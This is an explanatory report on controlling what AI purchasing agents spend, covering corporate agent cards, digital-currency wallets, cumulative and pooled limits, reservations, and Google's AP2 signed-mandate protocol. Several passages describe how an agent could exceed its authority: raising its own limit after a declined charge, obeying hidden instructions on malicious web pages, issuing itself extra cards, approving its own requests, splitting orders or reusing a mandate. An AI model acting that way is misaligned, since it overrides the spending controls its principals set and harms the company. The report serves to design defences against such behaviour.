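A spending limit is of little use if the agent can change it. The agent may raise the limit after a declined charge so it can finish its task, or it could follow a hidden instruction to raise it.

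Letting an agent create cards also lets it raise its own spending limit. If each card has a $1,000 limit and the agent can issue itself ten, its real limit is $10,000. The basic rule is that an agent may ask for more money, but someone else must grant it. It's fine to let an agent freeze a card or lower a limit, since the worst result is usually a missed purchase.

Mercury builds this rule into its agent cards, and customers can't turn it off. Mercury first says on its help page that an agent "can never create new cards", but further down it says that agents can create ordinary cards, just not agent cards. The narrower statement matches Mercury's developer documentation. *Issue and manage cards via API* describes how software can issue virtual cards, which exist only as numbers, and change their spending limits. According to *Create a card*, the software can choose debit or credit, name the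 cardholder and set a limit.

The agent can't spend on an ordinary card because it can't retrieve the full number. It could still create a card without approval and assign it to an employee, who could then use it. The protection also depends on the agent being unable to sign in as a person. If Aldwick lets its agent use a web browser where the laboratory manager is already signed in to Mercury, a rule that only people can change limits in the app may not help much. A company that only needs the agent to buy things should keep it out of the app and not let it create any cards.

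On Stripe, what an agent can do with cards depends on the access the company gives it. *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, Stripe's documentation for its standard AI agent connection, lists ways to read information about issued cards and cardholders but none to create them. Stripe does let agents create both for some accounts. It requires a person to confirm certain actions on the standard connection, such as sending money and making refunds.

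A limit on a cardholder covers all of that holder's cards, so creating ten more cards under one name doesn't raise the total that can be spent. An agent that can also create cardholders can avoid that limit by issuing cards to new ones. Stripe applies a default limit of $500 a day to a new card if no other limit is set, but ten such cards under ten new cardholders could spend $5,000 a day. The software command that lowers a card's limit can also raise it, so the agent should never hold a key that allows that command.

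According to Ramp's *Introduction*, a Ramp agent can see and do only what the person who connected it can, so an agent connected by a junior employee is more restricted than one connected by an administrator. Administrators, owners and some managers can raise a spending limit immediately, without a request, according to Ramp's *Temporary changes to spending limits on your card or funds*. Before one of them connects an agent, the company should check that the agent can't raise limits too.

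The catalog in Ramp's *Finance for teams that run on agents* includes instructions that let an agent approve pending requests on a person's behalf. If the laboratory manager's agent can both request a purchase and approve it in her name, Aldwick loses its segregation of duties. Ramp also offers identities that belong to the business rather than an employee, which are closer to the separate login an agent should have.

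### Several cards on one budget

When many cards draw on one budget, an agent can't raise its total spending limit by splitting a purchase across them. If Aldwick's agent requests six Ramp card numbers for $100 each, all six draw on the same fund, and a seventh fails if the fund held only $600.

Several employees may share a Ramp fund, and each may have an agent. Splitting a purchase between agents can hide its full price. If two agents each pay for half of an $800 instrument, each employee's records show a $400 charge, and only someone who looks at the whole fund will see $800. One agent can also spend the entire fund, leaving nothing for the others.

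When a company locks one cardholder out of a shared fund, Ramp lets the others continue to use it. That is helpful when one employee has lost a card, but less so when several agents have read the same malicious web page, because Aldwick would then need to stop all spending from the fund.

A budget also limits only the payments made from it. Ramp's *Payments* describes an early version of another method, x402, which lets an agent pay a seller's software directly from a separate wallet. Card and fund controls don't necessarily apply to that wallet. If Aldwick puts $500 in the wallet and gives the agent a $1,000 fund, the agent can spend $1,500 in total.

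### A cheaper quote from the wrong supplier

An agent can also exceed its authority while spending less than expected. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Put Corporate Card Spending Rules to the Test* (2026) gives the example of a company that approves a renewal with a named supplier. If the agent buys from a cheaper seller instead, the charge may be within the card's limit even though the company had not approved that seller.

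At Aldwick, the laboratory manager might approve a $340 seal kit from the usual supplier, and the agent might find one for $290 elsewhere. The second seller may be good, but it may also sell counterfeit parts or be a fake shop that used its web page to persuade the agent to switch. The manager approved the supplier's quality and terms as well as the price, so a lower price alone doesn't justify the change.

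A category restriction won't catch this, because both sellers are probably in the same category. Ramp's single-merchant number may not catch it either, because the agent names the merchant when it requests the number. Ramp's written instructions require new approval for a different merchant, but they only work if the agent follows them.

The stronger control is to record the approved supplier somewhere the agent can't edit and compare it with each charge. A company can do this with Stripe's allowed-merchant label if it writes the code. A Mercury budget restricted to one merchant name would do something similar. The name on a charge may differ from the name on the quote. Ramp's *Cards* describes standardized merchant names that should help match them, although a charge from a large online marketplace may not identify the seller.

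Companies already make checks like this for other payments. PYMNTS reports that 57% of the finance chiefs it surveyed required two approvals or a confirming phone call for outgoing payments. There is no time for a phone call during a card purchase that takes seconds. In a separate study, 61% of firms reserved real-time identity checks for high-value or high-risk payments, so a fake supplier that asks for $290 may get less scrutiny than one that asks for $29,000.

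### Availability in late 2026

Corporate cards for AI agents are available but new. PYMNTS's *FinTechs Hand AI Agents the Company Card* (November 2026) names Ramp, Mercury, Corpay and Sunrate as providers. Bacudo (2026), in *Mercury launches Spend with employee & agent cards*, reported the launch of Mercury's Spend on August 12. The Paypers reports that the service is open to all of Mercury's banking customers and to companies that bank elsewhere. Stripe asks businesses to apply or contact its sales staff.

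No public figures seem to exist on how many companies use these cards or how much their agents spend. The nearest evidence is a PYMNTS survey in which 52% of finance chiefs said they would use autonomous AI to recommend changes to cash reserves or the timing of payments, while fewer than one in three would let it reallocate budgets. Those questions weren't about cards, and an executive who wouldn't let an agent reallocate budgets might still let it buy office supplies.

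Ramp's agent cards don't yet support 3D Secure, an extra identity check that many online card payments need in Europe, Britain, India, Japan and Australia. A purchase there may therefore fail at checkout even if the agent has money in its fund and its manager's approval.

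## Limits on total spending over time and across many agents

How well a cumulative limit works depends on when the counting period starts, which agents share the limit, and whether the system updates the total before it checks the next payment.

Digital-currency wallets are a useful case because agents use them for very small, frequent purchases. The amounts below are in dollars because the wallets mostly hold USDC, a digital token meant to be worth one US dollar. A company can dispute a card charge, but Fireblocks, which manages digital-currency accounts for companies, warns that digital-currency transfers are irreversible.

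### A wallet with its limits outside the agent

Suppose Aldwick's agent looks up the properties of alloys in an online database that charges 50 cents a search. Fireblocks' *x402 Agent* describes how the agent would pay:

1. The agent asks for a record, and the database's server replies with a price.
2. The agent writes a payment message and asks Fireblocks to sign it.
3. The agent repeats its request with the signed message attached.
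4. The seller collects the money and sends the record.

The agent never holds the private key, the secret code that signs payments, so it can't pay without Fireblocks. The agent's own software enforces no spending limit. It can check that the account has enough money, but this only prevents failed payments. If the account holds $200 and the company has set no other rule, the agent can pay $200 for a 50-cent search.

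The balance is therefore the first limit, and Fireblocks recommends keeping it small. The company can then add a cap on each payment (Fireblocks suggests $1 or less for purchases like these), a cap per hour or day, a list of allowed recipients, and a threshold above which an employee must approve the payment on a phone. Fireblocks applies these rules on its own systems, so they still apply if an attacker takes over the computer that runs the agent. It also recommends that two people approve any change to the rules.

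A balance limits losses only until the next refill. If Aldwick tops the account up to $200 every Monday morning, a faulty agent could spend $200 on Sunday night and another $200 a few hours later. An automatic refill supplies more money without any check, whereas a person who has to approve the refill may ask why the account is empty.

The recommended caps may not work with this payment method under Fireblocks' standard rules. The agent pays by signing a "typed message", and Fireblocks' list of rule types shows no amount or time limits for these messages. The rules can only allow all typed messages from an account, block them or send them to a person. A newer Fireblocks feature, in early access, can limit typed messages by amount and destination on supported platforms. Aldwick should test its caps by having the agent attempt a $2 payment against a $1 limit. If the payment goes through, the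 balance may be the only limit on the agent's spending.

### Four caps at Circle, one at MetaMask

Circle, which issues USDC, offers agent wallets with more limits built in. A customer who sets custom limits must set four: per transaction, per day, per week and per month. Circle requires each to be at least as large as the one before it. A wallet without custom limits can spend $100 a month.

Daily and weekly limits give people time to notice a problem. Suppose Aldwick limits an agent to $100 per transaction, $200 a day, $500 a week and $1,000 a month. An agent that spends as fast as it can will use up the month's money on the tenth day. Without the weekly limit, it would do so on the fifth day, and without either the weekly or the daily limit, it would do so on the first.

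Confirming a change to the limits requires a one-time code that Circle sends by email. An agent that can read that mailbox might be able to approve its own increase, so Aldwick should not give the agent access to it.

MetaMask, a widely used digital wallet, has a single limit on the total that leaves the wallet in 24 hours. According to MetaMask's *Outflow policy*, this limit is an approval threshold: a payment that exceeds it can still go through if the owner approves it through a second device or an email link. The owner can also turn the limit off by switching from "Guard Mode" to "Beast Mode", but this requires the same approval, according to MetaMask's *Trading modes*.

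Wallets also differ in what they count as spending. If an agent exchanges $10 of USDC for another currency and then exchanges that for a third, MetaMask counts $20, although the owner still has about $10. But it doesn't count signed messages that let somebody else collect money later, which is how the alloy database collects its 50 cents. Circle counts the full amount of a withdrawal permission when the agent grants it, so permission to take $80 uses up $80 of the limit even if the other party takes only $5.

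| | Fireblocks | Circle | MetaMask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting period | Up to 360 hours, chosen by the company | A day, a week and a month | 24 hours |
| Above the limit | Refuse, or ask for approval | Refuse | Ask for approval |
| Spending that can escape the limit | Typed messages, under the standard rules | Permissions granted earlier, and wallets imported from elsewhere | Signed messages, and anything in Beast Mode |

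### Calendar periods and rolling windows

A limit of $1,000 a day can allow $2,000 in a few minutes if it resets at midnight. An agent could spend $1,000 at 11:58 p.m. and another $1,000 at 12:01 a.m., and each payment would be within its own day's limit.

A limit of L per calendar period lets an agent spend up to 2L in quick succession, L just before a reset and L just after it. The agent can't spend more than 2L in any stretch as long as one period, because such a stretch overlaps at most two periods. Chainlink's *VolumeRatePolicy*, a spending rule for blockchain programs, works this way. With its example limit of 10,000 units, an account could send 20,000 around a reset. Stripe's card limits and Base's *Spend Permissions*, for wallets on the Base blockchain, also reset the total to zero at the start of each period.

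A rolling window has no fixed reset time. Privy, which supplies wallets to software developers, offers a limit that counts spending over the previous 24 hours. A wallet that has spent $90 of a $100 limit can't send another $15. If it sends the full $100 at 11:59 p.m., it can't send any more until 11:59 p.m. the next day.

This keeps the total in any 24 hours at or below L. When the system approved the last payment in that period, it checked that that payment and all those in the preceding 24 hours added up to no more than L. The proof assumes that the system handles one payment at a time, which isn't always true.

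The boundary between calendar periods matters more when the periods are long. A calendar limit of $100 a day allows at most $3,100 in any 30 days, compared with $3,000 for a rolling limit. But a calendar limit of $3,000 a month allows $6,000 over the last day of one month and the first day of the next. A company that prefers calendar months, perhaps because its budgets follow them, can add a daily limit. With a limit of $300 a day, the agent could spend only $600 on those two days.

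Even a rolling window doesn't detect a purchase that an agent splits by waiting. Suppose Aldwick's laboratory agent, with its thresholds of $500 an order and $3,000 in 30 days, needs $4,000 of vacuum fittings and has bought nothing recently. It could place six orders of $480, wait 31 days and spend the remaining $1,120 in three more orders. None of the nine orders would reach the manager, because each is under $500 and the window limits only how fast the agent spends, not the total for one requirement.

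Cumulative limits do catch faster splitting, and Fireblocks' *Policies are an important security tool* recommends them for this reason. But they have to come first in the rule list, because Fireblocks applies only the first rule that matches. Suppose Aldwick's first rule allows any payment below $500 and its second requires approval once the day's total reaches $3,000. The tenth $400 payment of the day matches the first rule and goes through. Fireblocks adds it to the total, now $4,000, but never checks the second rule.

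### The limit for twenty agents

If each of N agents has its own limit of L, together they can spend N × L. Twenty agents with limits of $500 a day each can spend $10,000 a day. If the limits reset at midnight, the agents can spend $20,000 within a few minutes, half just before midnight and half just after.

Fireblocks' *Policy rule parameters* gives an example with three people, each of whom may transfer up to $1 million in four hours. Together they can transfer $3 million if the system counts each person separately, but only $1 million if it adds their transfers up. This depends on one setting, which somebody could easily overlook.

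Opening new accounts increases N, just as issuing new cards does. Circle allows each user up to five agent wallets, for a combined limit of $500 a month at the default of $100 per wallet. Chainlink's rule counts every account separately, so a new account starts with a full allowance.

A shared pool fixes the total but lets one agent spend all of it. Fireblocks instead recommends a separate account for each agent, so that an attacker who controls one agent can't reach another agent's money. If Aldwick wants to risk no more than $3,000 across twenty agents, each account can hold $150. But then no agent can buy the $340 seal kit, even when the other nineteen accounts are untouched.

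Aldwick could instead combine a $3,000 daily pool with a $500 daily limit for each agent. The most it could lose in a day is still $3,000, any agent can buy the seal kit, and it would take at least six faulty agents to empty the pool. US rules for automated stock trading also require limits on the total, not only on each order.

Adding up payments by recipient helps catch purchases that several agents split between them. Fireblocks can total what a group of users sends to one destination. Suppose three of Aldwick's agents each order one $8,000 measuring station from the same supplier. A rule that requires approval once the company's payments to a single supplier exceed $10,000 in 15 days would hold the second payment, although no agent has paid more than $8,000. The rule would also hold some unrelated purchases from large suppliers, so Aldwick might need higher thresholds for those suppliers.

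### Payments at the same moment

This arithmetic works only if the system has the current total when it checks a payment. Suppose a pool has $100 left and three agents each request $60 at the same moment. If the system checks all three requests before recording any of them, it finds $100 available each time and approves $180.

Privy acknowledges this problem. It updates the total only after it signs a payment, so several simultaneous requests may all pass, and it says its limits are for "disaster prevention, not strict real-time enforcement". It recommends adding a per-transaction limit, which reduces the possible overspend. If twenty requests can arrive before the total changes and each is for at most $5, the worst case is that all twenty pass when only $5 is left, and the pool goes $95 over its limit. With a $60 limit per transaction and $60 left, it could go $1,140 over.

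The full solution is to reserve the money before paying. The system checks the balance and subtracts the amount in a single step that no other request can interrupt. The first request for $60 leaves $40 available, and the other two fail.

*APEX* (2026) describes a payment system for agents that buy online services. It formally states that accepted requests can't add up to more than the budget if the system checks every request before the payment becomes final and no request has a negative cost. For simultaneous requests, the check must also count money the system has already promised to other requests.

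Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, tested the problem with three helper agents that shared a budget for using a language model. The budget was 60 thousandths of a cent, and each helper's call to the model cost 23. Without a reservation, all three helpers saw enough money and spent 69 in total, in all 30 trials. When Khan made each helper reserve money first, none of the 30 trials exceeded the budget. The trials were nearly identical by design, so they show how the failure happens but not how often it would occur in practice.

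A company that reserves generously will turn away some purchases it could have afforded. Here, nobody knew in advance exactly what a call would cost, so each helper had to reserve 31. The first reservation left only 29 of the budget of 60, and the other two helpers had to stop, even though two calls would have cost 46 in total.

### When an agent gives its helpers a budget

Agents often pass parts of a job to other agents, and the World Economic Forum's rule for such cases doesn't limit what several helpers spend in total. Taking each helper's money out of the parent agent's budget would limit the total. *Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) describes a software library, released in October, that does this. If a parent has $500 and gives a helper $50, the parent has $450 left. Ten helpers with $50 each would use up the budget. The library also prevents a parent with a limited budget from creating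 a helper with an unlimited one.

An earlier version of the library accepted negative amounts, so a parent with $500 could give a helper −$50 and end up with $550. An agent that could choose the amount could therefore have raised its own limit. The same version also let an agent continue after its dollar budget had run out. Sikaroudi fixed both problems in the next release.

*APEX*'s guarantee reasonably excludes negative costs, but purchasing systems have to handle refunds. The safest approach is to give the agent no control over refunds and add money back to the budget only when the bank or supplier confirms the refund.

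Concordat also relies on the company's own program to report accurately how many dollars the agent has spent, because it has no price information of its own. If the program fails to report a $340 order, that order doesn't count against the budget. Sikaroudi's experiments tested whether agents waited for a customer's confirmation before changing a booking, not whether the dollar budgets worked.

Dividing money in advance can also leave every helper with too little. When Khan split the budget of 60 into three shares of 20, no helper could reserve the 31 it needed, and the group did nothing. With a budget of 100, each share was 33, and all three helpers finished, spending 69 in total.

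Khan's software uses the programming language Rust to prevent a different kind of error. If a programmer writes code that gives two helpers the same budget, or spends a budget after handing it over, the program won't compile. A carefully written Python program kept to the budget just as well in the experiment, but with the Rust version the programmer can't forget to take the precaution.

### Reserving first and settling later

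Reservations need a rule for settling them, since the final price may differ from the estimate and some orders fail. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) sets out such rules for a system that runs agents much as an operating system runs programs. It distinguishes a simple check, which rejects an action that is too large but sets nothing aside, from a reservation, which sets aside the most the action could use.

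The system later settles the reservation against what the action used. If it can prove that the action never started, it releases the whole reservation. If the action may have started but the result is unknown, and there is no better measurement, the system charges the maximum.

Agent libOS applies these rules to computing resources such as model calls, amounts of text and processing time. Zhang notes that its counters don't represent money spent, but the method would also work for purchases. Suppose Aldwick's agent has $500 and orders the $340 seal kit by card. The system reserves $391 because an online merchant can usually collect 15% more than the authorized amount.

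| What happens | Reserved | Charged | Still available |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system reserves the maximum | $391 | $0 | $109 |
| The supplier collects $352 | $0 | $352 | $148 |
| Or the order provably never left Aldwick | $0 | $0 | $500 |
| Or the connection fails and nobody knows the result | $0 | $391 | $109 |

Orders that get no reply are common enough to need a rule. The supplier may have accepted the order just before the connection failed, so an agent that simply tries again may buy two kits. Agent libOS doesn't repeat such an action automatically. *APEX* recognizes repeated requests. In all ten of its tests, a repeated payment request returned the original payment token and did not create a second payment.

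Agent libOS also charges each action to the agent that took it, to that agent's parent and so on up the chain. Suppose a helper has a limit of $100, its parent $500 and the laboratory's lead agent $3,000. When the helper spends $60, they have $40, $440 and $2,940 left. The parent could give ten helpers limits of $100 each, and together they couldn't spend more than $500. Under Concordat, the parent would have to set those limits at $50 each. Charging up the chain makes better use of the money, but the first five helpers can spend all of it before the others start.

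### A catalogue of 63 overruns

Khan's paper, published in June 2026, contains the best public record of agents exceeding their budgets. Khan searched the public problem reports of 21 open-source projects on GitHub for words such as "budget", "runaway" and "infinite loop". From 167 candidates, he kept 110 that described a loss, a specific cause or a developer's admission of the problem. He counted 63 of these as confirmed incidents. The other 47 were mostly reports of missing safeguards that developers had acknowledged, or requests for new ones.

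A second person classified the reports independently. The two classifiers agreed closely on each report's type (a kappa of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). They agreed much less on what had caused the overruns (0.44), so the counts by cause are approximate.

Repeated attempts were the most common cause, accounting for 27 of the 110 reports. In these, an agent typically fails at a task and keeps trying, paying for the model each time. Another 22 involved costs that the software reported badly or not at all. Twelve involved software without a proper budget limit, and 11 involved agents that handed work to several helpers, with the risk that the helpers would spend at the same time. One user lost about $2,150, the largest loss, and another spent $235 in four days.

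A company can't use the catalogue to estimate how likely an overrun is, because Khan searched for failures in projects that already showed signs of them. He also found no case in which anyone prevented an overrun before a user had paid for it. This is weak evidence against preventive limits, because people rarely report overruns that were prevented.

Khan also tested five tools that developers already use to control agents. Three limited the number of steps an agent could take, and two tracked its spending but checked the total only after each call to the model. All five exceeded a two-cent budget in all 30 trials. A limit on steps doesn't restrict how much each step costs, and a check after the call is too late to prevent the spending. Khan's own software, which reserved the money before each call, stayed within the budget each time.

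These incidents mostly concern the cost of running models, not purchases from suppliers, and the two need separate limits. An agent stuck in a loop can run up a $2,000 bill with its model provider without ordering anything. A wallet or card limit won't stop this if Aldwick pays the provider from another account.

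## Signed purchase mandates in the Agent Payments Protocol

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is a set of open technical rules that Google created for purchases by AI agents. The buyer digitally signs a mandate, which states what an agent may buy or pay. The card issuer and the supplier can then check what the buyer approved. Without a mandate, the issuer sees the price and the shop's name, and the supplier sees the order, but neither can tell whether the buyer wanted it. If anyone changes the mandate's text after it is signed, the signature no longer matches.

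Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol in September 2025. Google's *We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* announces version 0.2, the latest, and the protocol's transfer to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops open standards. PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments* (2026) dates that announcement to April 28, 2026. The details may still change, because a working group will evaluate the protocol as one starting point for its own specifications, according to the FIDO Alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions*. Older articles, such as PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*, use the first version's terms, "intent mandate" and "cart mandate".

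### Open and closed mandates

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* defines one mandate for the goods and another for the payment. Each has an open form, which states conditions in advance, and a closed form, which covers one specific purchase.

| | Checkout mandate | Payment mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Open, signed by a person in advance | Acceptable items, quantities and merchants | Acceptable amounts, payees, cards and dates |
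| Closed, signed by the agent at checkout | The merchant's exact order | The exact amount, payee and card |
| Who checks it | The merchant | The credential provider, the card network and the merchant's payment processor |

The credential provider, such as a digital wallet that holds Aldwick's card, supplies the payment details. If the person is present at checkout, she signs the closed mandates herself and doesn't need open ones.

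The protocol's designers assume that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so they treat every language model as a possible attacker. The person signs on a "trusted surface", such as a screen in a wallet app, that no language model controls. The merchant and the payment companies must also run their checks in ordinary code, so a supplier's chatbot can't approve an order for ten seal kits when the person authorized one.

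### One purchase in the manager's absence

Suppose the seal kit for Aldwick's vacuum pump is out of stock. The laboratory manager wants the agent to buy one when it returns, from either of two suppliers, for at most $360 including shipping. The purchase goes through these steps:

1. The agent drafts an open checkout mandate for one kit from either supplier, and an open payment mandate for up to $360 to either supplier from Aldwick's card.
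2. The trusted surface shows the manager both drafts. She confirms with her fingerprint, and the surface signs them. Both mandates include the agent's public key, so another program that steals them can't use them. The manager then leaves.
3. Three days later, the agent finds a kit for $352 with shipping and fills a cart. The supplier signs the order and sends it to the agent.
4. The agent writes closed mandates for this order and signs them with its own key. Both contain a hash of the supplier's order, which is a short code that changes if anyone edits the order.
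5. The agent sends the open and closed payment mandates to the wallet. The wallet checks the $352 and the payee against the manager's conditions and issues a payment token for this purchase.
6. The agent sends the token and both checkout mandates to the supplier. The supplier checks that the order matches its current cart and the manager's conditions, then requests payment.
7. The supplier's payment processor checks the payment mandates inside the token and confirms that they belong to this order.
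8. The processor sends a signed payment receipt to the agent, the wallet and the card network. The supplier sends the agent a signed checkout receipt.

If a hidden instruction makes the agent order ten kits, the order fails the supplier's check in step 6. If the agent finds a kit for $400, the wallet refuses in step 5. The supplier normally doesn't receive the payment mandate, so it can't see Aldwick's $360 limit and raise its price to match. This protection disappears if the supplier processes its own payments.

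The payment mandate doesn't list the goods, so only the merchant has to check them, and a dishonest merchant has little reason to reject a sale. A fake shop would also ignore a rule that only two other shops may sell the kit. Aldwick should list the approved suppliers in the payment mandate as well as the checkout mandate, so that the wallet checks them too. This would also stop an agent from buying from a cheaper seller that the manager never approved.

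The protocol's sample programs use mock payment companies. They show that the steps work together, but not how carefully real merchants would check mandates.

### What a payment mandate can limit

AP2 defines eight payment constraints, which are conditions that a person can put in an open payment mandate:

| Constraint | What the signer states | When a payment passes |
|---|---|---|
| Amount range | A currency, a maximum and, optionally, a minimum | The currency matches and the amount is within the range |
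| Budget | A currency and a maximum total | This payment plus all earlier payments under the mandate is no more than the maximum |
| Agent recurrence | A frequency and, optionally, a maximum number of uses | Enough time has passed since the mandate's previous use, and the number of uses is within the maximum |
| Allowed payees | A list of merchants | The payee is on the list |
| Allowed payment instruments | A list of cards or accounts | The card or account is on the list |
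| Allowed payment initiation providers | A list of companies that may start the payment | The company is on the list |
| Execution date | An earliest date, a latest date or both | The payment date is within the period |
| Reference | The hash of one open checkout mandate | The order uses that checkout mandate |

The amount range limits each transaction, and the budget limits cumulative spending. Recurrence lets an agent use a mandate more than once. Its possible frequencies are on demand, daily, weekly, every two weeks, monthly, quarterly and annually.

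Let M be the maximum for one payment, B the budget and n the maximum number of uses. The kth payment, p_k, must satisfy:

- p_k ≤ M
- p_1 + p_2 + … + p_k ≤ B
- k ≤ n, with enough time since the previous use

The most the agent can spend is therefore the smaller of B and n × M. If the manager authorizes one kit a month for a year at up to $360 each, the agent can spend at most $4,320. With a $4,000 budget, eleven purchases at $360 would pass ($3,960 in total) and the twelfth would fail. If she allows purchases on demand and sets neither a budget nor a maximum number of uses, nothing limits the total the agent can spend before the mandate expires.

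The budget never resets, so a company that wants to allow $1,000 a month across several purchases needs a new mandate each month. As with any calendar limit, the agent could spend two months' money around the changeover.

The recurrence rule leaves some details open. A payment passes if the maximum is at least equal to the "current occurrences", but the rule doesn't specify whether this includes the payment under review. If it counts only earlier payments, a mandate for twelve purchases allows a thirteenth. The rule also measures time from the previous "presentation" of the mandate, so a rejected attempt could use up the month's purchase. It also doesn't specify whether a month means 30 days or a calendar month.

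Confusion over units could cause a larger error. The definition of the amount range requires whole cents, and one full example writes $200 as 20000. But the short example for the same constraint has a maximum of 100.50, which looks like dollars. The budget is defined only as a "number", with 1000.00 as its example. If Aldwick writes a $500 budget as 50000 and the wallet reads it as dollars, the agent can spend up to $50,000. Aldwick should test the units with small payments before relying on either limit.

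### Using the same mandate twice

A mandate without a recurrence constraint should cover one purchase, but the required checks don't guarantee this. Suppose the agent reads a malicious web page and buys the seal kit from both approved suppliers for $352 each. Each supplier receives a valid mandate and an order for one kit. The wallet handles two payments, each below $360. Both purchases meet every condition, so Aldwick pays $704 for two kits.

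The main protection is a rule in AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* that an agent must not present an open mandate again until it has received a receipt rejecting the earlier attempt. Taken literally, this would also prevent monthly purchases, since a successful purchase produces no rejection, but the recurrence constraint is presumably an exception. The rule leaves compliance to the agent being limited, because the wallet, the card network and the payment processor may reject a second attempt but don't have to.

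The designers call this threat "double spend" and require that the receipts be protected from the agent's language model. They also suggest using ordinary code to check each closed mandate before signing it. If Aldwick keeps the signing key in a separate program, the model can mistakenly request a second signature but can't produce one. The company could also choose a wallet that always rejects duplicates. It would be better if the specification required this of every wallet, because a wallet that handles both payments can detect the duplicate when neither supplier can.

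### Splitting an order

The rule for items does more to prevent splitting. An open checkout mandate can list acceptable items and the quantity of each, and the order must match those quantities exactly. If Aldwick's director signs a mandate for three measuring stations, an order for one or four stations fails.

AP2 doesn't support spreading such a mandate over several checkouts. The designers say a later constraint could allow this, but warn that it must prevent duplicate orders. For now, an agent can't use one mandate to buy two stations from one supplier and the third from another, even if neither has three in stock. The director would have to sign separate mandates.

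People could also split a purchase this way. The laboratory manager could stay within her own limit by signing a separate mandate for each of the three $8,000 stations. The signatures would be genuine and every order would match its mandate, but nothing in the protocol connects the three mandates. Because the agent drafts them, it could also suggest the split, and she might approve each one without noticing the total.

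The items list is optional too. If the manager leaves it out and allows on-demand purchases, the agent can split an order into payments below the maximum amount, and only the budget limits the total.

### Who keeps the running total

Checking a budget requires keeping track of every earlier payment under the mandate. The specification requires this tracking but doesn't expressly assign it to one party.

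| Party | What it can count |
|---|---|
| A merchant | Its own orders |
| A merchant's payment processor | The payments it handles |
| The agent | Everything, but it is the party under the limit |
| The credential provider | Every payment that uses its cards or accounts |

The credential provider is the best party to track total spending under a mandate. It must check all the payment constraints before it issues a token, and it also receives and stores the payment receipts. If all payments under the mandate go through one provider, it can keep the total even when the agent buys from twenty merchants. It still has to reserve money for payments in progress, because the budget rule adds an amount to the total only after approval.

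An agent can exceed a mandate's budget when the mandate allows cards from two credential providers. If the budget is $1,000 and the agent spends $700 through each provider, each sees only its own $700, and together they approve $1,400. The card network may notice if both cards belong to it, but the specification doesn't require the providers to share a running total. Aldwick can avoid the problem by allowing only one card or account in each mandate.

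Even a single wallet has to count only per mandate, so signing more mandates raises the total, just as issuing more cards does.

The card industry is working on a shared record of what buyers have authorized. EMVCo (2026), the technical body that manages card payment specifications, released a draft framework on September 1 for cases such as recurring purchases and cumulative budgets. It proposes "Intent Services" where payment companies could register an authorization, look it up and update its status. In an example from PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments*, a consumer allows an agent $300 a month for groceries, and the fourth purchase takes the total over the limit, although the card is valid and the merchant has done nothing wrong. Payment companies could use a shared record to catch that purchase, but none of them has to adopt the framework.

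### Bringing the person back

A merchant or wallet can ask for the buyer's approval by returning the error `unresolved_constraint`. The error means that the merchant or wallet doesn't recognize one of the conditions or can't confirm that the order meets it. The manager can then come back, look at the final order and sign the closed mandates herself.

Suppose a manager asked for a seal kit that fits her pump, and the supplier isn't sure which of two versions she needs. The supplier can ask her before accepting the order. This is useful, but it's a poor substitute for an approval threshold because the supplier decides when to ask. If she wants to see every order above $500, the supplier may still prefer to complete the sale without asking.

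An order that clearly exceeds the mandate should instead produce `invalid_mandate`, which ends the attempt. The maximum amount is therefore a hard cap. If the kit costs $400, the agent has to ask the manager for a new mandate.

The agent also can't pass its mandate to a helper. AP2 treats this as possible in principle but outside the current specification. The manager could sign a separate mandate for each helper, but unlike some systems for dividing budgets between agents, the protocol wouldn't deduct those amounts from the first agent's budget.

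### Adding Aldwick's authority matrix

The protocol's user is a person with authority over the money. In a company, the person signing has only part of that authority. The manager's signature is evidence that she approved a purchase, but not that Aldwick allowed her to. (Whether the signature binds Aldwick is a separate legal matter.)

Some of Aldwick's rules fit into a mandate, but others need the company's own systems:

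| Aldwick's rule | What the mandate can state | What Aldwick must add |
|---|---|---|
| The agent may spend up to $500 an order alone | A maximum amount, with recurrence on demand | A check that the signer may grant this |
| The manager approves up to $10,000, and a director approves more | The signer's approval | A record of each person's limit, and a way to send the request to the right one |
| The manager must approve once the agent passes $3,000 in 30 days | A budget for that one mandate | A rolling total across all mandates |
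| The lawyer reads unfamiliar terms | Nothing | A hold on the order until she has read them |
| The agent's authority ends after six months | An expiry date | A way to cancel it earlier |

These checks are simplest to make before the mandate is signed. The protocol lets one organization fill several roles, so Aldwick could run its own trusted surface and connect it to the purchasing system. Merchants and payment companies would still have to trust the signatures, either because an issuer they trust vouches for the signer or because they accept the company that provides the agent.

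The system should compare the signer's limit with the most the agent could spend under the whole mandate. Suppose the manager wants to authorize one purchase a month at up to $900 for a year. Each payment is below her $10,000 limit, but all twelve could total $10,800, so the request should go to a director. A mandate with no maximum total should go to the finance chief or be refused.

Aldwick should also count mandates that the agent hasn't used yet. If the manager has already signed for one $8,000 measuring station, a second $8,000 mandate for the same supplier brings the total to $16,000 and should go to the director before the manager signs it. The total has to include her colleagues' mandates too. When a mandate expires, its unused amount can come off the total.

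Aldwick could instead write its rules into the mandate. The protocol allows new constraints if each has a unique name, a data format and a method for checking it. A May 2026 draft by individual contributors would add a family of constraints to Verifiable Intent, a related framework from Mastercard and Google. The draft is hosted by the IETF, which develops internet standards. But anyone who checks a mandate must treat an unfamiliar constraint as a failure. If Aldwick adds a "director approved" condition to its checkout mandates, suppliers whose software doesn't recognize it will refuse the orders or send them back for approval. That is safe, but Aldwick would lose most of the benefit of letting the agent buy alone.

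Aldwick also needs its own system for cancelling mandates. If the manager leaves the company, a mandate she signed may remain usable until it expires. AP2 recommends the shortest expiry that lets the agent finish its task, and its example mandates last one hour. It also recommends that the agent's software let people manage active mandates, but Aldwick should be able to block a mandate at the wallet rather than rely on the agent to cancel its own authority.

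## Knight Capital and the US rule on limits for automated trading

Stockbrokers let software commit their money long before AI agents could buy anything. A trading program can send thousands of orders a minute, too many for a person to approve. Since 2011, US rules have therefore required brokers to check orders against limits before sending them to the market. In 2012 Knight Capital, a US broker, lost more than $460 million because its most important limit was not connected to the program that sent its orders.

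### Forty-five minutes in August 2012

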